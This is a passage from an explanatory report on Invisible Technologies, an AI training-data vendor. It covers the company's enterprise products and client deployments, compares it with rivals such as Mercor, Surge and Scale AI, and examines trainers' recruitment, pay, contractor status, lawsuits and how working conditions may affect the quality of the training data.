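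The business side sells a set of software modules. An insurer that wanted an AI agent to handle simple claims might start with Neuron, which pulls together policies, emails, photographs and payment records and maps how they relate. Atomic records the steps the insurer's staff follow when they settle a claim. Axon runs the agents that carry out those steps. Synapse tests the agents' decisions, and people from the company's expert marketplace can review the difficult ones. (SiliconANGLE described Synapse as the tool for building automated workflows, a job that Invisible's announcement assigns to Axon.)

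Fitzpatrick argues that businesses cannot adopt AI without "forward-deployed engineers," whom a supplier places with a client to adapt its product to the client's data and habits. This makes the enterprise business more like consulting, Fitzpatrick's former profession, than like selling subscriptions to finished software.

Fitzpatrick advises companies to pick two or three problems that matter, try one, and pay an outside supplier only if it works. When Peter Diamandis, the host of Moonshots, asked whether Invisible was still paid according to the money it saved, Fitzpatrick said it was paid for "outcomes in various ways." Paying for outcomes requires a way to measure them. A call centre already tracks how long a call takes, what it costs and how satisfied customers are, so both sides can tell whether an AI agent has improved those figures. An investment memo has no such baseline, because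 every firm wants a different length and format. Invisible therefore builds a test for each client that compares the AI with the client's own experts on the same task.

A co-host of Moonshots doubted that this kind of tailoring would last. He said Bloomberg had trained a language model on its own financial data, and general models from the leading developers had overtaken it within months. Fitzpatrick replied that he was proposing that companies adapt existing models, not build their own, and that no general model has information about how a particular law firm wants its merger agreements to look. His reply answers the Bloomberg example but is less convincing as a case for further training, since a capable model can often follow a firm's style from a few documents in its prompt. The client would still need someone to organise the documents and test the result, and Invisible also sells that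 work.

### What the deployments achieved

Invisible's best-documented deployment is for the Charlotte Hornets, an NBA basketball team. Ordinary statistics cover points and rebounds but not how players move and create space. Invisible adapted computer vision models to track players' movements in single-camera footage from many college and international arenas. The Hornets used the data to prepare for the 2025 draft, in which NBA teams choose new players. Patrick Harrel, who runs the team's basketball analysis, said in a statement on Invisible's website that the data "played a key role in validating our 2025 draft analysis." The statement confirms that the team used the data, but neither Invisible nor the Hornets has published a comparison of the players the data favoured with those the team would otherwise have chosen.

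Invisible was using Neuron to combine patient and practice records for Lifespan MD, a network of private medical practices, while keeping identifiable data with each doctor. In December 2025, Fitzpatrick described the project as work in progress and gave no results.

Invisible's website gives larger numbers with less support. It says the company saved the stock exchange operator Nasdaq 10,000 developer hours, about five people's work for a year, and built an AI investment assistant for an unnamed client at "90% lower cost." It does not say who measured the hours or what the assistant's cost was compared with. Both are a supplier's claims about its own work, and neither has a published method, as Cohere's tests of Command A do.

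Invisible's claim about 80 percent of top models has changed its meaning over time. In January 2025 the company said that 80 percent of the world's leading AI model providers trusted it. In September it announced that it had trained models for more than 80 percent of those providers, while Fitzpatrick, in a post the same day, counted models instead of providers. The company's World Economic Forum profile says its approach has improved models for over 80 percent of top AI companies. Eight out of ten developers could each have bought one small project, which would make the January claim true and Fitzpatrick's badly misleading.

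The company also wants government work. It hired Sharon Woods, who had worked at the White House and the Pentagon, to lead public-sector sales. It also took part, with the defence contractor SAIC and Vatn Systems, in a US Navy exercise on unmanned underwater vehicles. Its role was to automate the analysis of vehicle and sensor performance. The announcement of the exercise doesn't include test results.

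Simon Case became a part-time adviser to Invisible in October 2025, according to the Wikipedia draft. Case had been Britain's Cabinet Secretary, the country's most senior civil servant, and he consulted the committee that advises former officials on outside jobs before he accepted.

### How its rivals compare

Invisible is small beside its best-known competitors, though the figures vary in age and quality. Mercor's are the most recent. Sacra estimates its revenue, and Riley (2026) reported its latest funding in *Mercor raises $750M at $20B valuation to take AI agent evaluation*. Moreau (2026) gives Surge's 2025 revenue in *Edwin Chen’s Surge AI Helps Tech Giants Pursue AGI* but doesn't say where the number comes from. Scale's revenue figure comes from Asplund and is nearly two years old. Its valuation comes from *Meta投资的Scale AI聘请前Spotify首席财务官* (2026), a bulletin from the Chinese news service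 Sina Finance (新浪财经).

| Vendor | Revenue | Valuation |
|---|---|---|
| Invisible | $200 million annualized, December 2025 | Over $2 billion, September 2025 |
| Mercor | $3 billion annualized, October 2026 | $20 billion, November 2026 |
| Surge AI | $1.4 billion in 2025 | $15 billion to $30 billion, discussed in 2025 |
| Scale AI | $1.5 billion annualized, about the end of 2024 | $29 billion, 2025 |

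Mercor began with an AI recruiting tool and now draws on a network of more than five million experts. Weinberg and Hornstein, in *Mercor’s Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show*, reported gross revenue of $614 million for the first half of 2026, 70 percent more than in all of 2025. The way vendors book revenue cannot explain Mercor's lead over Invisible, because even if two thirds of that revenue went to contractors, Mercor kept about $205 million in six months, roughly what Invisible was billing in a year.

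Surge comes closer to Pedraza's original ideal than Invisible does. Edwin Chen, a former Google and Meta engineer, founded it without outside investors, and Moreau puts Chen's stake at 75 percent. Sacra's *Surge AI* attributes the company's growth mainly to about 12 AI labs. SiliconANGLE (2025) cited a Reuters report that Surge was profitable, with more than $1 billion in annual revenue, when it began talks about its first funding round.

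Scale started by labelling images for self-driving cars and built a largely automated platform. Clients upload data to it, and software and people label the data. In 2025 Meta paid $14.3 billion for a 49 percent non-voting stake in Scale. Scale's co-founder Alexandr Wang became Meta's chief AI officer and remains Scale's chairman.

The deal put Scale's other customers in an awkward position, because Meta builds models that compete with theirs. A training project shows what a lab is trying to improve, and a lab may not want to share that with a supplier half owned by a rival. (Invisible has a link to Meta too: one of its directors, Charlie Songhurst, also sat on Meta's board when Invisible announced its round.)

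Scale has since turned towards businesses and governments. Dina (2026), in *Scale AI names ex-Google Cloud COO Francis deSouza as CEO*, treated the appointment as a sign of that change. In early December 2026 Scale cut dozens of jobs from the team that serves AI labs, according to *Meta-Backed Scale AI Cuts Dozens of Frontier Data Jobs in Fresh Restructuring* (Faisal, 2026). Faisal still lists OpenAI and Google among the team's clients, and Scale says it continues to invest in that business. The cuts are consistent with labs taking work elsewhere after the Meta deal, but Scale has not given that as the reason.

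Turing, which began by matching companies with remote software engineers, competes for the same contracts. 20VC's *Mercor CEO & Co-Founder, Brendan Foody* (2025) listed it with Scale, Surge and Mercor as a leading data provider. Comparable recent financial figures for Turing are hard to find.

Mercor, valued at ten times as much as Invisible, is now following it in serving ordinary businesses. Foody (2026) argues in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* that a company can take a capable open model and train it further on the company's own work for a fraction of what a leading lab spends. Mercor first builds each client a custom test, much as Fitzpatrick says Invisible does.

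Both companies have reason to look for customers beyond the makers of foundation models, the large general models behind products such as ChatGPT. Those makers supplied about 91 percent of Mercor's revenue in the first half of 2026, and one of its customers, Meta, suspended its work with Mercor after a security breach that March. Mercor told investors it expects the share to fall below a third by 2030.

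## How are the trainers recruited, paid and treated?

Invisible's trainers far outnumber its roughly 350 staff. The 5,000 trainers Pedraza counted in September 2024 lived in more than 100 countries, and he described them to Reuters as people with doctorates and master's degrees and as "knowledge work specialists." Sacra's *Invisible as AWS for labor* puts the workforce at more than 3,000. Neither source explains whether its figure covers people working on a given day or everyone who has signed up, and the two can differ greatly when work is organized by project.

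Because clients want specialists for short projects, an expert may have a week of work from Invisible and then none. Fitzpatrick said in Fast Company's *How human expertise is quietly powering AI* in late 2025 that a client might expect the company to line up 50 experts in computational biology overnight and deliver usable data within a week. He said most of Invisible's work is "hyper-specific experts for short sprints at a time."

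Vendors still need generalists. Edwin Chen of Surge told the magazine that models also require steady training on basic problems. *Is 'Sweatshop Data' Really Over* (Perrigo, 2025) disputed the claim that low-paid data work is disappearing.

### Joining Meridial

Invisible recruits through Meridial, its marketplace for contractors. According to Meridial's *Work at the frontier. On your terms*, a newcomer needs recognised expertise, clear written English, a computer, and a camera to confirm their identity. They fill in a profile and apply for projects. If Meridial accepts them for one, they sign a statement of work that sets out the task, hourly rate and expected length. Meridial's *Help center* lists more than 700 engagements in 12 fields but warns that joining doesn't guarantee work.

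Meridial mentions only a "brief confirmation step" before people apply, but individual projects can require much more. A listing reposted by the job site Remote Rocketship was for an Estonian language expert, ideally with a master's degree or doctorate, who had publications, teaching or practical experience of linguistic analysis. In 2023, contractors joining the OpenAI work had to pass a certification.

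A degree is weak evidence that someone can find the flaw in a model's argument, and interviewing thousands of specialists is slow. In March 2026 Invisible Technologies (2026) announced an agreement to acquire WeCP, an Indian company that makes technical assessments. WeCP had more than 18,000 assessments for fields such as engineering, banking and healthcare, and Invisible planned to build them into Meridial. The announcement includes no evidence that people who do well on WeCP's tests produce better training data.

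### Advertised pay

Reuters reported that Invisible paid up to $40 an hour in 2024, depending on where the trainer lived and how complex the work was. Sacra's estimate of $15 to $20 is closer to the rates in Invisible's listings for general work. Meridial's listing *College students & recent grads* offers $15 to $20 for evaluating search results. The job site PitchMeAI carried Meridial listings for an "AI Generalist" at $20 in May 2026 and for a training and development specialist at $8 to $65 in February 2026.

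An applicant can learn little from that last range because it is so wide. Invisible sets the final rate by experience, expertise and location, so two people with the same skills may earn different amounts for the same task. The practice is common in the industry. Silva's *Big Tech sets unfair terms and conditions for AI data workers globally* cites a survey by the research project Fairwork that found online workers in poorer countries had substantially worse conditions than those in richer ones, even when they did the same tasks for the same client equally well.

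Rivals often advertise higher pay. The Mercor rates below come from Fast Company, and the rates for Outlier, a subsidiary of Scale AI, come from AFP's *Behind generative AI curtain is gruelling, low-paid human work* (2025). The rate for micro1, another vendor, comes from AITraining.jobs, which collects listings from across the industry.

| Vendor | Work | Advertised hourly pay | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
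| Invisible | Evaluating search results | $15–$20 | Undated |
| Invisible | AI Generalist | $20 | May 2026 |
| Invisible | Training and development specialist | $8–$65 | February 2026 |
| micro1 | Prompt and response evaluator | $40–$70 | 2026 |
| Outlier | Experts in biology, Malay or coding in Spanish | $30–$50 | October 2025 |
| Mercor | Bilingual Spanish marketing expert | $20–$60 | Late 2025 |
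| Mercor | Legal expert | $90–$120 | Late 2025 |
| Mercor | General practitioner in Ireland | $160–$185 | Late 2025 |

The closest match is between Invisible's generalist and micro1's evaluator, whose rate is two to three and a half times as high. One pair of listings proves little, since micro1 may want more experience. But a broader count points the same way. On December 5, 2026, AITraining.jobs' *AI Training Jobs & Remote AI Trainer Jobs* (2026) gave a median of $50 an hour across 3,262 advertised rates on 49 platforms. (The median treats each advertisement alike, whether it seeks one physician or a hundred students, so it isn't what the median trainer earns.)

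### Unpaid tests and waiting

Meridial promises to pay for every minute spent on a project, but makes no such promise about time spent applying and taking tests. A trainer who spends two unpaid hours qualifying for a project that pays $20 an hour would average $19.05 an hour, counting the unpaid time, if the project lasted 40 hours, and $13.33 if it lasted four. Unpaid tests therefore lower trainers' average hourly pay more when projects are short, unless one test qualifies them for many projects.

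The best numbers on unpaid time come from elsewhere in the industry. For *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a union of Google workers (AWU-CWA) and an advocacy group (TechEquity) surveyed 160 US data workers between April and July 2025 and interviewed 15 of them. Fifty-three percent said they were not paid for qualification tests. Two thirds spent at least three hours a week at their computers waiting for tasks, and only 30 percent said they were paid when no tasks were available.

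The median wage was $15 an hour, for a median of 29 paid hours a week. A worker with that wage and those hours who spent three unpaid hours a week waiting would average $13.59 an hour, and eight hours of waiting would reduce that to $11.76. The independent contractors in the survey had a higher median wage, $20.50, but 56 percent of them said their training was unpaid.

These numbers may not describe Invisible, which was not among the 28 vendors that respondents named. The researchers also found participants through social media and workers' networks, so people with grievances may have been more likely to answer.

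### The March 2023 layoff

According to Business Insider, Invisible's managers explained at a staff meeting in March 2023 why 31 contractors on the OpenAI work had lost their jobs. Kamron Palizban, the vice president of operations, said OpenAI wanted fewer contractors because its business needs had changed. Many of the 31 had worked on projects whose return did not justify the cost to OpenAI.

Grace Matelich, a partner and operations manager at Invisible, said the company then decided whom to keep using measures such as "quality" and "throughput", the amount of work a trainer did. Some of those who lost their places had scored poorly, while others were still joining and had not reached the standard for certification. Invisible offered many of the 31 a move to another OpenAI team, so fewer than 31 probably left the company.

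Matelich told the remaining contractors that they were there because the company trusted them to "operate with excellence." That may have been sincere, but it made the layoff sound like a judgment on the people who had gone, when the company was making cuts because OpenAI had changed its plans. Trainers' risk of being cut depended more on whether OpenAI wanted their project than on how good they were.

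OpenAI could shrink the work without dismissing any of its own employees, and it was still hiring at the time. Invisible lost some billing but also stopped paying the contractors. A contractor with no other client could lose their whole income. Invisible reduced the harm by offering contractors places on other teams, but this depended on OpenAI having other work.

Larger cuts followed when Google ended its contract with Appen in 2024. Google said it did so to improve efficiency. It had supplied about 30 percent of Appen's revenue, according to Silva, and Appen cut at least 100 direct employees. The number of independent contractors who lost work is unknown. A year earlier, workers on the Google project had won a raise from $10 to $14.50 an hour.

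Invisible is exposed to swings in customer spending. Palazzolo's *The Data Labeling Company Serving Chinese Model Builders* names it, along with Scale and Turing, as an important vendor in an industry whose customers cut back from time to time.

### What contractor status means

Meridial says its trainers are not employees of Meridial or Invisible. It offers them no health insurance or paid leave, expects them to supply a secure computer and fast internet, and leaves them to handle their taxes. In the US, contractors generally have no right to a minimum wage, overtime pay or unemployment insurance. They also pay the employer's share of payroll tax, which is about $1.50 for an hour paid at $20. Most US employers can dismiss employees without notice, so contractors and employees may differ little in that respect.

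Jordan Crowley, a Californian who had worked for Invisible as an "Advanced AI Data Trainer" since May 2023, sued the company in San Francisco that November. Domb & Rauchwerger's *Class Action Complaint* (2023), written by Crowley's lawyers, alleges that Invisible controlled how its trainers worked but wrongly classified them as contractors, and that they went without overtime pay and proper breaks. It also alleges that Invisible required them to use a payments partner that charged a fee for access to their wages. Crowley sought to represent everyone who had worked for Invisible in California as a contractor during the previous four years, including trainers. The complaint gives only Crowley's side and does not prove these claims.

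In California, a company that classifies a worker as a contractor must prove that the classification is correct. In most cases it must show that the worker is free from its control, does work outside its usual business, and has an independent trade. The second condition looks hard for a human data vendor to meet, because it sells AI training. Invisible could argue that Meridial is a marketplace that introduces contractors to projects, and that the contractors choose when to work. But Invisible also assigns tasks and checks the results, and clients pay it for that management.

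Crowley's allegations resemble those against Invisible's larger rivals:

- Steve McKinney, a former worker for Scale AI, alleged that its Outlier division promised $25 to $40 an hour and then reduced or denied payments, as New England Biz Law Update's *AI company sued for wage theft, misclassification* (2025) reported. Scale agreed to settle the case for $12.5 million, according to the law firm blog King & Siegel's *Scale AI Pays $12.5 Million Over Claims It Built Its AI Pipeline*.
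- A proposed class action accused Surge of deliberately misclassifying its annotators, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Training Firm Surge AI Hit With Worker Misclassification Suit* (2025).
- Mercor faced at least seven class actions within weeks of its 2026 data breach, as Bindley (2026), in *Workers sue $10 billion AI startup for collecting and exposing personal data*, reported.

The US Department of Labor dropped an investigation of Scale AI in May 2025, according to Gazetteer SF. No regulatory case against Invisible has come to light, and Data Work Landscape, TechEquity's guide to the industry, does not appear to have a profile of the company.

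Independent testimony about Invisible is also scarce, probably in part because of confidentiality agreements. The contractor who showed Business Insider his work stayed anonymous because he had signed one. Across the industry, vendors often don't tell trainers whose model they are improving. One worker in the AWU-CWA and TechEquity survey said confidentiality agreements had made it harder to describe the job on a résumé.

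### Complaints, and reasons to stay

The trainers Meridial quotes on its website like the flexibility. Mary, in the US, can take her son to school each morning, and Faraaz, in Bangladesh, fits the work around studying and making music. The company chose these testimonials, but workers in the union's survey also valued remote work and flexible hours. Thirty-four percent of respondents had a disability. For some of them, and for people caring for relatives, an ordinary workplace was not realistic.

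Some experts have other motives too. Alice Chiao, an emergency physician who trains models for Mercor, told Fast Company she hopes AI will take over medical paperwork and leave doctors more time with patients. Mark Esposito, a Harvard economist who works with micro1, wants to stop models from giving policymakers bad advice. Mercor and micro1 both stand to benefit from such accounts.

The work is insecure even when it pays well. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) describes a workforce of laid-off professionals, underemployed writers and recent graduates with advanced degrees, some earning $150 an hour or more, whom the platforms treat as expendable. A vendor that recruits too many people can also leave each with little to do. When the rival platform Mindrift celebrated its 10,000th member, one worker told the Pulitzer Center that there was not enough work for that many.

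In the AWU-CWA and TechEquity survey, 31 percent of respondents said a vendor had suspended them, usually without pay. A former Outlier worker lost access for three months, received what looked like an automated reply from support, and returned only after a manager intervened. Workers in poorer countries report worse treatment. Ephantus Kanyugi, of Kenya's Data Labelers Association, told AFP that labellers zoomed in on the wounds of dead people and received no mental health support.

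Vendors dispute parts of this account. Scale told AFP that it warns workers about disturbing material, lets them stop a task at any time, offers mental health resources, and pays at least the local minimum wage. Appen told Silva that new pay rates guarantee all its contributors the equivalent of the local minimum wage. Fairwork had scored four of the vendors in Silva's study, all below five out of ten. Scale called Fairwork's method "overly subjective in key areas."

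### How working conditions could affect the data

A trainer who is short of time may choose the answer that looks better without checking it. Most respondents to the union's survey had a target time for each task, and more than half of those said it was often too short for accurate work. A worker at the vendor Telus described having five paid minutes to check a video that could last three hours. At Outlier, some tasks expired at the time limit and paid nothing, so a trainer who was nearly finished had a strong reason to submit whatever was ready.

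The effect depends on the kind of mistake trainers make. Suppose careful trainers pick the better of two answers 90 percent of the time, but a fifth of all comparisons come from trainers so rushed that they choose at random. Overall, trainers then pick the better answer 82 percent of the time. Under the reward model's formula, the gap between the two answers' scores shrinks from 2.2 points to 1.5. The model still learns the right preference, but more weakly. If rushed trainers instead share a bias, such as favoring confident answers, more data from them will reinforce it.

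Unclear grading can do similar harm. Only 14 percent of respondents found the standards for staying in their job completely clear. A business specialist at Outlier said that a reviewer without business expertise had marked down a response, and that managers preferred workers to raise their average by doing more tasks rather than appeal. A trainer in that position learns to write what reviewers will accept, so any mistakes the reviewers make enter the data.

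Turnover adds to the problem because new trainers must learn how the instructions apply to difficult cases. The survey's respondents had spent a median of one year with their current employer. Invisible's short sprints may give trainers even less time to learn. However, a narrow project needs less practice than a broad one, and a specialist brings knowledge that a long-serving generalist lacks.

The survey recorded what workers thought about their accuracy but did not measure it. The error-prediction study by Peters, Hashemi and Rae comes closer to measuring it, but did not test whether better pay or more time would have prevented the errors. A vendor could test that by giving similar trainers the same tasks with different time limits and having experts grade the results blind. Invisible does not appear to have published such a test.
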